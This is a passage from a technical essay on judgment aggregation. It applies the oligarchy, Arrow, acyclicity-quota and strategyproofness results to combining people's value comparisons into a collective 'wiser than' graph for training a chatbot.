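Step 1 shows that the same coalitions win every edge. Section 2 gave the argument for complete rankings, and it also works for graphs with gaps. Suppose Ana and Ben win candour → comfort, everyone ranks comfort above autonomy, and only Ana and Ben rank candour above both. The rule accepts candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy, so by transitivity it must also accept candour → autonomy. Only Ana and Ben support that edge, so they win it too.

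That changes the value at the end of the edge. To change the value at the start, let everyone rank autonomy above candour and only Ana and Ben rank both above comfort, so that they win autonomy → comfort. By changing one end at a time, the argument can pass through all six edges:

candour → comfort, candour → autonomy, comfort → autonomy, comfort → candour, autonomy → candour, autonomy → comfort.

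One more change leads back to candour → comfort. Endriss and Grandi call the general version of this result the Neutrality Lemma. It means that a developer gets neutrality even without asking for it.

Step 2 shows that if two coalitions win, the people who belong to both also form a winning coalition. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe form a winning coalition, and so do Ben, Chloe and Dina. The proof uses the following profile.

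| | candour → comfort | comfort → autonomy | candour → autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Chloe | yes | yes | yes |
| Dina | no | yes | no |
| Emil | no | no | no |
| Rule | accepts | accepts | must accept |

Everyone's graph is transitive. The rule accepts the first two edges because winning coalitions support them, so it must accept the last one. Only Ben and Chloe support that edge, so they form a winning coalition by themselves. Majority rule fails here because it accepts the first two edges, which have three votes each, but rejects the last one, which has two.

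Step 3 shows that adding people to a winning coalition never makes it lose, so monotonicity, like neutrality, follows from the other requirements. Suppose Ben and Chloe form a winning coalition, and everyone ranks candour above comfort. Ben and Chloe also rank comfort above autonomy, and therefore candour above autonomy. Emil ranks candour above autonomy too, but does not compare comfort with autonomy. Ana and Dina make no other comparisons. The rule accepts candour → comfort by unanimity and comfort → autonomy because Ben and Chloe win it. It must then accept candour → autonomy, whose supporters are exactly Ben, Chloe and Emil, so those three also form a winning coalition.

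Step 4 identifies the fixed group. There are finitely many coalitions, so applying step 2 repeatedly shows that the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition. This group has at least one member, because the empty coalition cannot win. Suppose its members are Ben and Chloe. By step 3, every coalition that contains both of them wins, and no other coalition can win, because both belong to every winning coalition. The rule therefore accepts an edge exactly when Ben and Chloe both accept it. Either of them can block any edge, neither can impose one alone, and Ana, Dina and Emil have no influence.

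Mathematicians call a collection of groups a filter if it excludes the empty group, contains the overlap of any two of its groups, and contains every group that includes one of its groups. On a finite set of people, a filter consists of one fixed group and all the groups that contain it, which is why the proof concludes that the rule is an oligarchy. Conversely, every oligarchy preserves transitivity. If Ben and Chloe both accept x → y and y → z, they also both accept x → z, so the rule returns x → z too.

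### Does this apply to "wiser than"?

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B with other important values. It is natural to read this relation as a strict partial order, which is irreflexive (no value is wiser than itself) and transitive but need not be complete (some pairs of values may have no ranking).

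The table shows that adding irreflexivity to transitivity does not block the proof, because it excludes none of the graphs that the richness conditions require. The last column gives a complete ranking that would serve the same purpose, which will be useful for the Dictatorship Theorem.

| What the proof needs | Strict partial order | Complete ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| With comfort → autonomy given: neither candour → comfort nor candour → autonomy | comfort → autonomy | comfort, autonomy, candour |
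| With comfort → autonomy given: both of those edges | candour → comfort, comfort → autonomy, candour → autonomy | candour, comfort, autonomy |
| With autonomy → candour given: neither candour → comfort nor autonomy → comfort | autonomy → candour | comfort, autonomy, candour |
| With autonomy → candour given: both of those edges | autonomy → candour, candour → comfort, autonomy → comfort | autonomy, candour, comfort |
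| None of e₁, e₂, e₃ | the empty graph | autonomy, comfort, candour |
| Only e₁ | candour → comfort | autonomy, candour, comfort |
| Only e₂ | comfort → autonomy | comfort, autonomy, candour |
| e₁ and e₃ but not e₂ | candour → comfort, candour → autonomy | candour, autonomy, comfort |
| All of e₁, e₂, e₃ | candour → comfort, comfort → autonomy, candour → autonomy | candour, comfort, autonomy |

Here e₁ is candour → comfort, e₂ is comfort → autonomy and e₃ is candour → autonomy. The first four rows cover contagion and the last five cover implication. Any other three values could replace these, so the Oligarchy Theorem applies to "wiser than".

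The last column also shows that the theorem still holds if every participant must rank all the values and only the collective result may have gaps. According to *Classification aggregation* (2026), the philosopher Allan Gibbard considered a similar case in 1969 in which individuals could also report ties.

Some people's answers may not form a strict partial order. Each participant in the moral graph study judged only three pairs of values. Someone might agree that A is wiser than B and B wiser than C without seeing A compared with C, so their graph is not transitive. The theorem then applies only if the developer assumes the participant would have agreed that A is wiser than C and adds that edge.

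### Why completeness leaves a dictator

An oligarchy with two or more members cannot guarantee a complete result. If Ben ranks candour above comfort and Chloe ranks comfort above candour, an oligarchy of Ben and Chloe accepts neither edge. Only a one-person oligarchy, which is a dictatorship, avoids this. The four steps still work when everyone must submit a complete ranking, because participants can submit the rankings in the last column of the table. This proves Arrow's theorem for strict rankings.

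Endriss and Grandi's own proof differs slightly and shows how power ends up with a single person. If the participants split into any two camps, one ranking candour above comfort and the other comfort above candour, a complete result must contain one of these edges, so one camp must be a winning coalition. A filter with this additional property is an ultrafilter.

Now suppose that Chloe, Dina and Emil win when Ana and Ben oppose them. Next, suppose Chloe opposes the other four. If Chloe wins, she is the dictator. If the other four win, then by step 2 Dina and Emil also form a winning coalition, because they are the only people in both winning coalitions. Finally, if Dina opposes everyone else, either she wins and is the dictator, or she loses and Emil is the dictator. The same procedure works for any finite number of participants.

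Giving up completeness does not avoid dictatorship if the developer replaces it with another disjunctive property, even one as weak as nontriviality. Nontriviality requires the output to have at least one edge whenever every participant has submitted one. An oligarchy of Ben and Chloe fails this requirement because it returns an empty graph when Ben submits only candour → comfort and Chloe submits only comfort → candour.

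### Only unanimity is left

An oligarchy of Ben and Chloe violates anonymity, since exchanging Ben's graph with Ana's can change the result. The only anonymous oligarchy is the one that includes everyone, which is the intersection rule. So an anonymous, unanimous, grounded and independent rule that always preserves transitivity can accept only the edges that every participant accepts.

This rules out every quota below unanimity. Suppose the developer requires four votes out of five. Everyone except Emil ranks candour above comfort, and everyone except Ana ranks comfort above autonomy, so both edges pass. If neither Ana nor Emil ranks candour above autonomy, that edge gets only three votes and fails. With 500 participants, a quota of 499 has the same flaw, because two groups of 499 may have only 498 members in common.

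Under the intersection rule, one objector among 500 can remove an edge. If each of 500 people independently had a 99% chance of accepting an edge, it would survive only about 0.7% of the time, compared with 95% for five people. Consulting more people therefore weakens the target, which defeats much of the purpose of asking them.

The intersection rule drops an edge if even one person never considered it, just as if that person had rejected it, because a graph does not distinguish between the two. The 500 participants in the moral graph study gave at most 1,500 answers between them. Unanimous support for an edge would take 500 of those answers, so at most three edges could have survived, even if everyone had seen the same stories and agreed with all of them. The stories varied with each participant's concerns, so the rule would almost certainly have returned an empty graph. The study instead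 required only a majority to support an edge.

A natural fix is to ignore people who have not compared a pair. The rule could accept x → y if at least one person accepts it and nobody accepts y → x. This does not quite satisfy independence as defined here, because whether the rule accepts x → y also depends on who accepts y → x. Even so, it does not preserve transitivity in the two-person example from Section 1, where it gives the same result as the union rule.

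The same problem can arise before anyone ranks the values, when duplicates are merged. Klingefjord and colleagues had 85 values in their graph after merging duplicates. Suppose a developer instead asked participants which descriptions express the same value and decided each pair separately. The relation "expresses the same value as" should be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1986 that only oligarchies preserve these properties under the usual requirements, a result that Endriss and Grandi derive from their own theorem. Under those requirements, an anonymous rule could merge two descriptions only if every participant considered them the same.

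### Which requirement to give up

Dietrich and List (2005) argue in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* that impossibility results matter more as a guide to which conditions to relax than as proof that consistent aggregation is impossible.

One option is to relax unanimity and groundedness. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, notes that Elchanan Mossel worked out all the rules that become available when Arrow's theorem no longer assumes unanimity. Some are quite natural. For example, a developer could fix candour at the top and let a majority of the five participants decide between comfort and autonomy. This rule is anonymous and independent and always returns a complete ranking, but candour stays at the top even if everyone wants comfort there. That may be acceptable for a principle the developer regards as essential to safety.

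With this approach, majority votes can settle only pairs that have no value in common, because Arrow's theorem applies again if the developer leaves the order of three or more values entirely to the participants. The 85 values in the moral graph form 3,570 pairs, and votes could decide at most 42 of them. The developer would have to fix the order of the other 3,528, which would leave little point in consulting the public.

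Independence is a more promising candidate. Endriss and Grandi place it "at the very centre" of their impossibility results, and every step of the proof depends on it. Without independence, Ana and Ben could win an edge in one profile and lose it in another where the same two people support it, so the idea of a winning coalition would no longer make sense.

A case from research on merging the beliefs of several agents supports this diagnosis. Pedrito Maynard-Zhang and Daniel Lehmann found reasonable ways to merge orderings after changing two of Arrow's conditions. They weakened independence and replaced completeness with negative transitivity, and they stressed that both changes were important. Endriss and Grandi point out that replacing completeness alone would have achieved nothing, because negative transitivity is also disjunctive. The new possibilities must have come from weakening independence.

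Independence is also doubtful for values because it makes a rule ignore indirect evidence. If people agree that candour ranks above comfort and comfort above autonomy, they have given some evidence that candour ranks above autonomy, even if few of them compared those two directly. Ignoring this evidence loses little when everyone ranks everything, but it loses a lot when each person judges three pairs out of thousands, because most of the evidence about any given pair is then indirect. Independence has benefits, such as the protection against misreporting described in Section 1, but they are worth little to a developer whose only fair option is the intersection rule.

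The developer could also ask whether a collective value graph must be transitive, since the definition of "wiser than" does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose someone no longer needs comfort as a value because they have learned kind honesty, which balances comfort with candour. Later they replace kind honesty with precision, which they think captures what really mattered in it. Without kind honesty, they may need comfort again. Precision would then be wiser than kind honesty, and kind honesty wiser than comfort, but precision would not be wiser than comfort.

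Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they "assume a level of transitivity" for moral values. Their method relies on this assumption because it ranks values with PageRank, which counts a vote for A over B and a vote for D over A as indirect support for D over B. They found only one small cycle in the collective graph, which is encouraging but does not establish transitivity, since a graph without cycles can still lack edges that transitivity requires.

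Dropping transitivity from the graph may also only delay it until training, when the graph is converted to scores. Scores can match any graph without cycles, transitive or not. In the profile from step 2, the majority rule accepts candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy but rejects candour → autonomy. Any scores that match the two accepted edges also place candour above autonomy, so the model would learn a comparison that the rule rejected and only two of the five people accepted.

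Requiring transitivity only where it seems safe doesn't help much either. Endriss and Grandi prove that a unanimous, grounded and independent rule that is also neutral must be an oligarchy if it preserves even one implicative property, such as transitivity for a single chain of three values. Neutrality replaces step 1 of the proof, and the other steps need only one chain.

If the developer gives up transitivity but insists on completeness, cycles become unavoidable. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that these cycles can include every value. If a rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions, always returns a complete result and is not a dictatorship, some profile produces such a cycle. They argue that this cycle leaves no information about the overall ranking, since no value can count as first, second or last. A cycle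 among only three values could still leave another value clearly on top.

This conclusion seems too pessimistic. Under majority rule, the profile constructed in the proof yields comparisons that all fit a single ranking except one, which places the lowest value above the highest. With 85 values, 3,569 of the 3,570 comparisons would agree. A developer could recover a sensible ranking by dropping the remaining one, but identifying it requires looking at all the others, which independence does not allow. The theorem also shows only that such a profile exists, not that real participants are likely to produce one.

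## Does it help to accept gaps in the ordering, or to forbid only cycles?

A developer who wants to keep independence can still relax the requirements on the collective graph. The developer could keep the graph transitive but leave some pairs of values unranked, or could also give up transitivity and require only that the graph contain no cycles.

### Leaving some values unranked

*Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons to accept gaps in the ordering. People can easily compare two flats but may be unable to compare a flat with a house. And if half a group prefers one option and half prefers the other, it may be best to leave the two unranked.

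If the combined ordering may have gaps, Arrow's theorem no longer forces a dictatorship, because only the completeness requirement ruled out oligarchies with several members. But the Oligarchy Theorem still holds, so these oligarchies are the only new options the developer gains.

Pini and colleagues call someone a weak dictator if the collective result never reverses any of their rankings. If Ben is a weak dictator and ranks comfort above candour, the collective graph either ranks them the same way or leaves the pair unranked. Every member of an oligarchy has this power, so under the intersection rule everyone has it.

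Gaps in what participants submit can be more useful. Suppose each person names one favourite value and leaves the others unranked. Pini and colleagues prove that the majority rule then always returns a transitive graph. For the result to contain both candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy, a majority would have to accept each edge. Any two majorities share a member, who would have accepted both edges, but nobody submitted such a chain. The same argument works if people sort the values into an upper and a lower tier. However, the result can't contain a chain either, so it never orders three values from top to bottom. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each name their favourite, no edge gets two votes, so the result contains no comparisons at all, which also removes the cycle from Section 1.

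### How little decisiveness brings the dictator back

A developer might accept gaps in the middle of the graph but want one value that ranks above all the others, for the chatbot to fall back on, or one that always gives way. An oligarchy of Ben and Chloe can't guarantee either. If Ben ranks comfort first, then autonomy, then candour, and Chloe ranks autonomy first, then candour, then comfort, they agree only that autonomy ranks above candour. Comfort remains unranked against both, so the result has no top or bottom value.

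Pini and colleagues prove that if an independent and unanimous rule always returns a graph with a top or a bottom value (possibly several tied), at least one participant is a weak dictator. There can't be two, because if they submitted exactly opposite rankings, the result could not contradict either of them, so it would leave every pair unranked and have no top or bottom value. Only one person therefore has this power, so the rule is not anonymous.

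Endriss and Grandi derive a full dictatorship from a similar requirement, mainly because their independence condition is stricter. It lets the decision on candour → comfort depend only on who accepts that edge, whereas Pini and colleagues also let it depend on who accepts comfort → candour.

Another natural demand is that the result rank two values whenever at least one participant does. Doyle and Wellman (1991) studied this demand in *Impediments to Universal Default Theories*. They wanted to combine a reasoning program's rules of thumb, which can conflict. For example, Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Their condition, conflict resolution, lets the result rank the pair in either direction or declare a tie, but not leave the pair uncompared. They concluded that only a dictatorship could satisfy it along with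 their other conditions, and Endriss and Grandi reach the same conclusion from their own theorem.

The situation is even worse if participants may leave gaps, because then no rule can satisfy the condition. Suppose only Emil compares candour with comfort, and he ranks candour higher. A grounded rule can't accept the opposite edge, so it must accept Emil's. By the same reasoning, it must accept Ana's edge when only she compares the pair. Emil alone and Ana alone would then both be winning coalitions. By the proof in Section 3, the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins, but here the overlap is empty. Even a dictatorship fails the condition, because the dictator may have no view on a pair that someone else has ranked.

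Doyle and Wellman also required the result to follow any ranking that someone holds and nobody opposes. This condition seems ideal for sparse data, but it conflicts with independence and transitivity even without conflict resolution. Suppose Ana's only ranking is candour above comfort, and Ben's only ranking is comfort above autonomy. The rule must follow both, so by transitivity it ranks candour above autonomy. If Ana and Ben both reverse their rankings, it must rank autonomy above candour. But nobody compared candour with autonomy in either case, so independence requires the same ranking of the two both times.

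A much weaker demand than full completeness still leads to a dictatorship. Suppose the developer requires a decision on just one pair, candour and comfort, and only when every participant has ranked it. Only an oligarchy with a single member can guarantee this, and that person then decides all the other pairs too.

If participants can report ties, the dictator may leave some decisions to others. Doyle and Wellman describe a hierarchy in which the second person decides wherever the first is indifferent, the third decides wherever the first two are, and so on. They compare it to a system of courts, in which the highest court to address a case decides it. They consider such hierarchies too rigid, because people lower down can't override one person above them even if they all agree. A public consultation would have even less reason to adopt such a hierarchy.

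### Forbidding only cycles

Endriss and Grandi's general theorems do not apply to acyclicity. All three features they rely on concern cases where someone has to accept an edge. Acyclicity can require people to reject an edge but never to accept one, because removing an edge from a graph without cycles can't create a cycle.

Forbidding only cycles makes new rules possible, provided that the developer also accepts gaps. A graph with exactly one edge between every two values and no cycles is a complete ranking, so Arrow's theorem would apply again.

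Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari (2008), in *Aggregation of Attack Relations*, studied acyclicity in debates, where each vertex is an argument and an edge means that one argument attacks another. If there are no cycles, it is clear that we should accept the arguments that nothing attacks and those whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments. They showed that a rule preserves acyclicity if it gives one or more people a veto over every edge. For example, a rule could accept an edge when at least three of the five participants accept it and Chloe is one of them. Every edge in the result also appears in Chloe's graph, which has no cycles, so the result has none either.

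This is better than an oligarchy because Chloe can't get an edge accepted without support from two others. But she still has a veto that the others lack. Giving everyone a veto would be fair, but it would bring back the intersection rule.

*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) shows that if there are at least as many values as participants, every neutral and independent rule that preserves acyclicity gives at least one participant a veto. The proof uses winning coalitions, which are the same for every edge because the rule is neutral.

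1. Take a possible cycle of k edges and any k winning coalitions. Suppose no one belongs to all k coalitions. Let the members of the first coalition accept the first edge, the members of the second accept the second edge, and so on. Nobody accepts the whole cycle, so every individual graph can be acyclic. But the rule accepts every edge, so the result contains the cycle. A rule that preserves acyclicity therefore needs every k winning coalitions to have a member in common.
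2. Now suppose nobody has a veto. Then for each of the n participants, there is a winning coalition that excludes them. Choosing one such coalition for each person gives at most n coalitions with no member in common. If there are at least n values, a cycle can be long enough to give each of these coalitions its own edge, which contradicts step 1.

For example, suppose the five participants compare five values, adding privacy and patience to the original three, and the rule requires four votes out of five. Each person accepts four edges of the following cycle and rejects a different one:

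candour → comfort → autonomy → privacy → patience → candour.

Each edge gets four votes, so the result is a cycle. With only four values, a cycle could not occur, because it would have at most four edges, each with at most one objector, and at least one of the five people would have to accept every edge.

The theorem needs neutrality, as Chen and Endriss show with a counterexample involving two people and two values, A and B. The rule accepts A → B if at least one person does, but accepts B → A only if both do. For the result to contain both edges, someone would have to accept both, and that person's own graph would be cyclic. So the rule preserves acyclicity, but neither person has a veto, since either can get A → B accepted without the other. The example also corrects a similar claim by Tohmé and colleagues, which did not assume neutrality.

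If an anonymous rule gives one person a veto, it must give everyone one. With 85 values, as in the moral graph, any neutral, anonymous and independent rule that excludes cycles would therefore require a panel of 85 or fewer people to agree unanimously on every edge. That study had 500 participants, more than the number of values, so the theorem allows a quota somewhat below unanimity.

### How large a majority rules out cycles

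The argument about shared members gives the exact quota. Suppose a cycle has k edges, each supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the participants. Fewer than 1/k of them object to each edge, so the objectors to all k edges together make up less than the whole group. Someone must therefore accept every edge in the cycle, which is impossible if all the individual graphs are acyclic.

The longest possible cycle passes through every value once. With m values and n participants, the quota q therefore rules out all cycles if

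q > n(m − 1)/m.

At any lower quota, a cycle through all m values can pass if the participants divide the objections among themselves. Endriss and Grandi show that every anonymous, neutral, independent and monotonic rule uses one quota for all edges, so no other such rule can do better. The table gives the quotas for 500 people who judge every pair.

| Number of values | Votes needed to rule out all cycles | Objectors who can block an edge |
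|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 250 |
| 3 | 334 | 167 |
| 5 | 401 | 100 |
| 10 | 451 | 50 |
| 20 | 476 | 25 |
| 85 | 495 | 6 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 |

For three values this is a large improvement, since guaranteeing transitivity would take all 500 votes, but for 85 values six objectors can still block any edge. If each person independently had a 99% chance of accepting an edge, it would pass about 62% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the intersection rule. At 98%, it would pass about 7% of the time.

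Because the quota is a proportion of the group, consulting more people no longer automatically weakens the target. With 5,000 participants and 85 values, an edge that each person has a 99% chance of accepting would pass about 88% of the time.

Giving up neutrality, as in the two-person example, helps only when there are few values. Suppose the developer fixes a default ranking and requires unanimity for any edge that goes against it. Every cycle contains at least one such edge, so the developer can lower the quota for edges that follow the default. With 500 people, this quota falls from 334 to 251 for three values but stays at 495 for 85 values.

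### What a graph without cycles leaves open

A developer can always extend an acyclic graph to a complete ranking. At least one value has nothing above it, so the developer puts that value first, removes it from the graph and repeats with the rest. The resulting ranking agrees with every edge.

But many rankings may be compatible with the same graph. If the only edge is candour → comfort, autonomy can go first, second or last. If a graph of ten values contains only five edges, each joining a separate pair, 113,400 rankings are compatible with it. The developer has to choose among them, and the choice may go against most participants. Under a quota of 451, for example, an edge with 450 votes fails, and a compatible ranking might reverse it.

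If training gives each value a score, leaving gaps in the ordering doesn't avoid the choice of how to fill them. In the example with one edge, candour must score higher than comfort. Autonomy can't tie with both, so any score it gets teaches the model to rank it above or below at least one of them. A developer could instead train only on the accepted edges, but then the model's own generalisation fills the gaps.

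Giving up transitivity also affects choices from a smaller set. Suppose the graph contains candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy but not candour → autonomy. If only candour and autonomy are relevant to a conversation, neither beats the other, although candour would win if the graph were transitive. Doyle and Wellman note that intransitivity leaves more options unbeaten. They accept it as a practical compromise, but warn that "we need not make a virtue of it".

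### When a high quota is usable

A high quota works best for a short list of broad principles. With three to five values, between two-thirds and four-fifths of participants must agree, which seems achievable for some comparisons. With 85 values, about 99% must agree, and ordinary answering mistakes could block an edge.

A developer with a long list of values could guard against short cycles only. A quota of 401 out of 500 rules out cycles of up to five edges, however long the list is. A longer cycle is still possible, but only if everyone rejects at least one of its edges and no edge has more than 99 objectors.

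Broad agreement makes such a pattern less likely, and a large enough group with the same ranking makes it impossible. If 100 people submit identical rankings, at least one of them must support every edge that gets 401 votes. Every accepted edge therefore matches their shared ranking, so the accepted edges can't form a cycle of any length. It is plausible that 100 people would rank five values identically, but hardly plausible that they would do so for 85.

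These guarantees depend on participants judging every pair. If the developer counts only the people who compared a particular pair, even unanimous support does not prevent cycles. Suppose Ana compares only candour with comfort and prefers candour, Ben compares only comfort with autonomy and prefers comfort, and Chloe compares only autonomy with candour and prefers autonomy. Each edge has unanimous support, but the three edges form a cycle. The moral graph's participants judged only three pairs each, so a quota cannot be the reason it has few cycles.

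Finally, the quota depends on how many values the developer lists. With 500 participants, an edge with 400 supporters passes if there are three values but fails if there are ten. Splitting one value into several similar ones therefore makes every comparison harder to approve, and merging duplicates makes approval easier.

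## When can people gain by misreporting their value comparisons?

Every rule so far treats participants' answers as honest, but someone who knows that the answers will shape a chatbot may submit whatever answers produce the chatbot they want.

The best-known result about such behaviour is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975. It covers rules that pick one winner from each person's ranking of some options. If at least three options can win and people may submit any ranking, then under every rule except a dictatorship, someone can sometimes get a winner they prefer by misreporting. Suppose five people each name the value that the chatbot should put first, the most-named value wins, and ties go to candour. Ana and Ben name candour, Chloe and Dina name comfort, and Emil prefers autonomy, followed by comfort.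 Candour wins the tie if Emil answers honestly, so he gets a result he prefers by naming comfort, which then wins three votes to two. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the theorem does not establish how hard such lies are to find, a question Section 6 covers.

### Believing something and wanting the group to accept it

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people's rankings express what they want. A value comparison expresses what someone believes about two values, and people's beliefs can differ from what they want. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The owner may still want an expert panel to deny it, because taxes on emissions will rise if the panel agrees. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) concludes that manipulation has no single natural definition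 when people report judgments.

In 2007, Dietrich and List dealt with this by separating the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. An opportunity depends only on the rule. Let Eᵢ be participant i's true graph. Participant i can manipulate the rule F on an edge e if, for some false graph Eᵢ*,

- F(E₁, …, Eᵢ, …, Eₙ) disagrees with Eᵢ about e, and
- F(E₁, …, Eᵢ*, …, Eₙ) agrees with Eᵢ about e.

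A rule is non-manipulable if nobody ever has such an opportunity on any edge. Whether someone with an opportunity also has an incentive to lie depends on how much they care about e and any other edges the lie would change.

### Which rules leave no opportunity

Dietrich and List proved that a rule accepting every possible profile is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

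Suppose first that an independent and monotonic rule rejects candour → comfort although Emil accepts it. By independence, his answers about other edges don't affect this one, so the only lie that could matter is to withdraw his support for it. But the rule rejected the edge even with his support, so by monotonicity it also rejects the edge without his support. The same reasoning applies if the rule accepts an edge that Emil rejects.

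Now suppose a rule is not monotonic, so that it accepts some edge without Emil's support but rejects it once he adds it. If Emil sincerely rejects the edge, he can defeat it by pretending to accept it.

Finally, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same people accept an edge, but the rule accepts it in only one. If we turn the first profile into the second by replacing one person's graph at a time, the decision on the edge must flip at some step, say when Dina's graph changes. Dina gives the same answer about that edge in both graphs, so one decision matches her answer and the other does not. If her true graph is the one that leads to the mismatch, she can make the decision match her answer by submitting the other graph.

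The quota rules from Section 1 are independent and monotonic, so they are safe in this sense. Botan and Endriss (2020) point out in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation* that no other standard rule for combining judgments has both properties.

Manipulation becomes a problem again when the result must also be coherent. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem covers rules that accept every profile of complete and consistent judgments and always return a complete and consistent result. For every claim that logic leaves open, the rule must also accept the claim under some profile and reject it under another. If the agenda is path-connected, which in ordinary logic means the same as totally blocked in Section 2, the only non-manipulable rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships.

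The proof uses the fact that a non-manipulable rule is independent and monotonic. Such a rule is also unanimous, because it accepts each claim under at least one profile and, by independence and monotonicity, keeps accepting that claim as the remaining people come to support it. By the last result in Section 2's table, the rule must then be a dictatorship.

Rankings of three or more values are path-connected. So is the tenure agenda if members also vote on the university's rule that tenure requires both good teaching and good research. Section 2 treated that rule as fixed, which allows a slightly wider range of aggregation rules. *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) shows that the surviving aggregation rules in that case are oligarchies, in which every member of a fixed group must agree before the committee accepts a positive claim. The fair version, in which the group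 includes everyone, is the heavily biased rule from Section 2.

Even this option disappears when the conclusion depends on the reasons in a more complicated way. Suppose a chatbot should give a warning if and only if candour ranks above comfort and either the danger is serious or the user has asked about risks. For a conclusion that mixes "and" with "or" like this, Nehring and Puppe's theorem leaves only dictatorships.

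### When an opportunity becomes an incentive

To connect opportunities to misreport with motives for doing so, Dietrich and List assume that people want the collective result to be close to their own judgments. One result is at least as close to Dina's graph as another if it agrees with her on every edge where the other does. Her preferences respect closeness if she never prefers the less close result. If each result agrees with her on an edge where the other does not, she may prefer either.

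Under this assumption, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is non-manipulable. If Dina has no opportunity on any edge, her honest graph produces a result at least as close as any lie would. If she has an opportunity on some edge, she might care only about that edge, in which case she would lie.

The last step shows how demanding the requirement is, since the rule must be safe however unevenly people weigh the edges. Assuming that everyone simply counts the pairs on which the result agrees with them makes the requirement easier to satisfy, but Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, shows that this helps very little. For complete rankings, no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategyproof even for people who count pairs, if there are at least five values and an even number of participants, or four values and a number of participants divisible by four.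 Lederer proved the smallest cases by computer and then extended them to larger ones. The theorem therefore applies to a consultation with 500 participants and four or more values. For odd numbers of participants, the question remains open in general, though rules that meet all the conditions exist for four values and three or five people.

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the participants' rankings. With three values, people who judge a result by how many pairs it orders differently from their own ranking can't gain by misreporting. With four values they sometimes can, as Lederer shows in an example that fits the chatbot case if privacy is added to the three original values.

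| | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ana | candour, comfort, autonomy, privacy |
| Ben | autonomy, privacy, candour, comfort |
| Chloe | privacy, comfort, candour, autonomy |
| Dina | comfort, autonomy, privacy, candour |
| Emil | candour, privacy, autonomy, comfort |
| Result if everyone is honest | privacy, candour, comfort, autonomy |
| Result if Dina swaps comfort and autonomy | autonomy, privacy, candour, comfort |

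The result disagrees with Dina on four of the six pairs when she reports honestly and on only three when she lies. But her lie also moves comfort, which she ranks first, from third place to last, so she does better to tell the truth if she cares mainly about comfort.

Lederer also measures the worst-case gain from lying by dividing the number of pairs on which the result matches the liar's true ranking by the number that match after an honest answer. With ten values there are 45 pairs, and under the Kemeny rule this ratio can reach at least 35, so a lie can raise the number of matching pairs from one to at least 35. For rules that give each value points for its position in every ranking, the ratio has no limit, because an honest answer may produce no matching pairs. The lowest ratio Lederer found, 8 for ten values, belongs to a rule that orders values by the worst position anyone gives them.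 That rule gives a single hostile participant great power over a value's position, which seems a serious drawback to accept for a lower worst-case ratio.

### Voting on reasons when people care about the outcome

In the tenure example from Section 2, whether a member gains by misreporting depends on their motives. Member 2 thinks the candidate is good at teaching but not at research, and so opposes tenure. If everyone voted honestly, premise-based voting would grant it. By denying that the candidate is good at teaching, member 2 can defeat that premise by two votes to one and so block tenure. Member 3 could do the same by denying that the candidate is good at research.

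Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they care only whether the group's conclusion matches their own, and reason-oriented if they care only whether the group's judgments on the premises match theirs. Under premise-based voting, outcome-oriented people can gain by lying about the premises, but reason-oriented people can't, because a separate majority vote settles each premise. Neither kind can gain by lying under conclusion-based voting, because people vote only on the conclusion and a false vote can only hurt their own side.

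If everyone is outcome-oriented, the two procedures produce the same decision on tenure. Members who oppose tenure can safely vote against both premises, because neither vote can help the candidate, and members who favour tenure can safely vote for both.

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Honest view of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no (honestly yes) | no | no |
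| Member 3 | no | no (honestly yes) | no |
| Majority | no | no | no |

Each premise now gets exactly as many votes as tenure would have got in a direct vote, so each premise passes only if tenure would have passed. The same holds for any number of premises that must all be true. Dietrich and List call this result surprising because writers on the discursive dilemma usually treat the two procedures as opposites.

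The procedures still leave different records, because only premise-based voting has the group decide on the reasons. When members are outcome-oriented, premise-based voting records that the candidate is bad at both teaching and research, although a majority believes the opposite on each point. Such a record would do more damage in a constitution for an AI model, because the model would apply the false principles to cases the voters never considered.

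Outcome-oriented voting also removes the accuracy gain described in Section 2, because premise-based voting then misses a true conclusion as often as conclusion-based voting does.

Supporters of deliberative democracy often argue that people who discuss reasons together come to care about the reasons themselves. Economists more often assume that people care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

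### Safety from lies, coherence and equal influence

The theorems on manipulation and those on coherence both use the independence condition. In *It all depends on independence*, Eckert and Herzberg (2009) study independent, non-manipulable rules that accept every claim everyone accepts and reject every claim nobody accepts. They show that, for totally blocked agendas that also contain certain combinations of claims, these rules are exactly the oligarchies if the result may leave some claims undecided, and exactly the dictatorships if it must be complete.

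The argument that a non-manipulable rule must be independent also applies to value graphs, because it replaces one person's graph at a time and does not require the graphs to be complete. By the Oligarchy Theorem in Section 3, a non-manipulable rule that is unanimous and grounded and always preserves transitivity must therefore be an oligarchy. If it also treats participants equally, it is the intersection rule.

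| Rule | No opportunity to manipulate | Always transitive | Equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
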